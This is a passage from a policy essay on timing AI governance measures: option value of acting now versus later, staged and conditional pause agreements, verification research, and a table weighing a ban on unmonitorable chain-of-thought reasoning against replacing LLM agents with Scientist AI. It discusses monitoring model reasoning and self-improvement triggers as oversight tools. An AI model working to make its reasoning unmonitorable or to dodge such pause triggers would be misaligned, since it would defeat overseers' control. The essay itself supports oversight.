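Slow projects can still be worth starting. In *Broad timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now, and about a one in five chance of arriving within five. A project that takes five years therefore keeps about 80 per cent of its value. A commenter on *Broad timelines* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50 per cent, which would leave half the value. To match a project that takes effect immediately, a five-year project would need 1.25 times the benefit on Ord's figure and twice the benefit on the commenter's. Research on how to verify an agreement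 could plausibly meet either standard, because many agreements would have almost no chance without it.

### Keeping the window open

A group that is not ready to act can still spend resources now to make later action easier. In the model, each percentage point it adds to F1 is worth 0.3. If F0 is 40 per cent and F1 is 10 per cent, acting now is worth 6.4 and waiting is worth 3. A programme that raised F1 to 30 per cent would make waiting worth 9, so the group should prefer the programme to acting now if it cost less than 2.6.

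The option to slow AI down later appeals to people who disagree about whether to act now. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill wrote that being able to slow AI down in future would be "extremely valuable". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

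**Staged agreements** begin with a small step that is useful on its own, such as MIRI's proposal that the United States and China first track their own chips. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were close to building dangerous systems at the same time, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. They could rehearse this for a week, long before they needed it. A rehearsal would cost little and show whether the inspections worked. However, governments may treat the first stage as enough and stop there.

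**Conditional commitments** take effect when certain evidence appears. A company can promise to stop in circumstances it doesn't expect, so it gives up less by signing early. Bostrom's models support the idea. When safety tests could inform the decision, the best plan was to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than to launch on a fixed date. In the scenario described above, with the starting risk unknown, tests raised the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, tests shortened the pause by two years because a good result made further waiting unnecessary.

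But the parties have to agree on the condition. Anthropic wants a way to slow down if AI starts improving itself faster than people can manage the risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but they can't find its edge once they reach the mist. A trigger based on self-improvement would have the same problem, because companies could argue for months about whether the self-improvement had begun. A better trigger would be a number that outsiders can check, such as the share of long research tasks that a company's agents complete without help.

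The trigger must also leave enough time to respond. Downloadable models have matched the best closed ones within three months to a year. If governments needed a year to enforce a halt, waiting for a model to show the dangerous ability would leave them too little time. They would have to use an earlier warning sign as the trigger and accept some false alarms.

**Verification research** can raise F1 without requiring anyone to give up a product, and its serial depth is a reason to start early. **Work on alternatives** gives people something to switch to and reduces what they lose if the route they leave was safe after all. Canada's heavy-water reactors show that an alternative can survive beside a dominant design, but only while someone keeps funding it.

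Companies may talk about future options to avoid present limits. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take". Outsiders can check whether a company has named a trigger for a pause, paid for research on inspections and let inspectors in, even though they cannot know its intentions. A company that has done none of these things has not made a later pause any more likely.

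### Six questions to ask of a proposal

The model and the cases suggest questions to ask about any proposal. The table applies them to two very different ones. One is Ord's proposal, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, to immediately ban AI whose chain of thought people cannot monitor. The other is for the whole industry to give up LLM agents in favour of Scientist AI.

| Question | Ban unmonitorable reasoning | Replace LLM agents with Scientist AI |
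|---|---|---|
| What will make it harder, and when? | More capable models, or a rival that switches; no known date | More investment and dependence on agents; already well advanced |
| What could people learn by waiting? | Whether reading a model's internal numbers can replace reading its text | Whether Scientist AI works on a large scale |
| What would they lose if the fear were wrong? | Some speed and performance, until they lifted the ban | Most of the income from agents and much useful work |
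| Is the alternative ready? | Yes, companies already use it | No, LawZero plans its first working products for 2027 |
| What would a failed attempt do to the next one? | Little, unless it convinced companies that their rivals would switch | It could discredit milder limits on agents |
| Would a smaller step keep the choice open? | A cap on depth, or a minimum score for readability | Money for Scientist AI, independent guardrails and a register of chips |

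The ban is a good candidate for early action. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that unmonitorable reasoning is worse, and that a mistaken ban would do a tenth as much harm as a justified one would do good. Acting now is then better unless the chance of success later is at least 96 per cent of what it is now. Readability is already falling, so it is hard to be confident that the chance will stay that high. The rule is hard to write because a cap on depth and a minimum score both have drawbacks. Governments could start with the cap, which is easier to audit, and set a date to review it, when researchers should know more about other ways to monitor a model.

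A complete switch to Scientist AI has almost no chance today because Scientist AI isn't finished. F0 is therefore close to zero, and even someone who is sure that agents are dangerous gains little by demanding the switch now. But leaving agents alone is still risky. If their makers and customers become more dependent on them every year, F1 will fall too, and a working Scientist AI might arrive too late for anyone to persuade the industry to use it. In the meantime, it makes sense to fund Scientist AI and limit the most dangerous uses of agents. Governments could also set a date for deciding whether to go further, such as a year after LawZero demonstrates its first products. Good results would strengthen the case for replacing some agents, and if the results were bad, governments would still have time to look for a different alternative.
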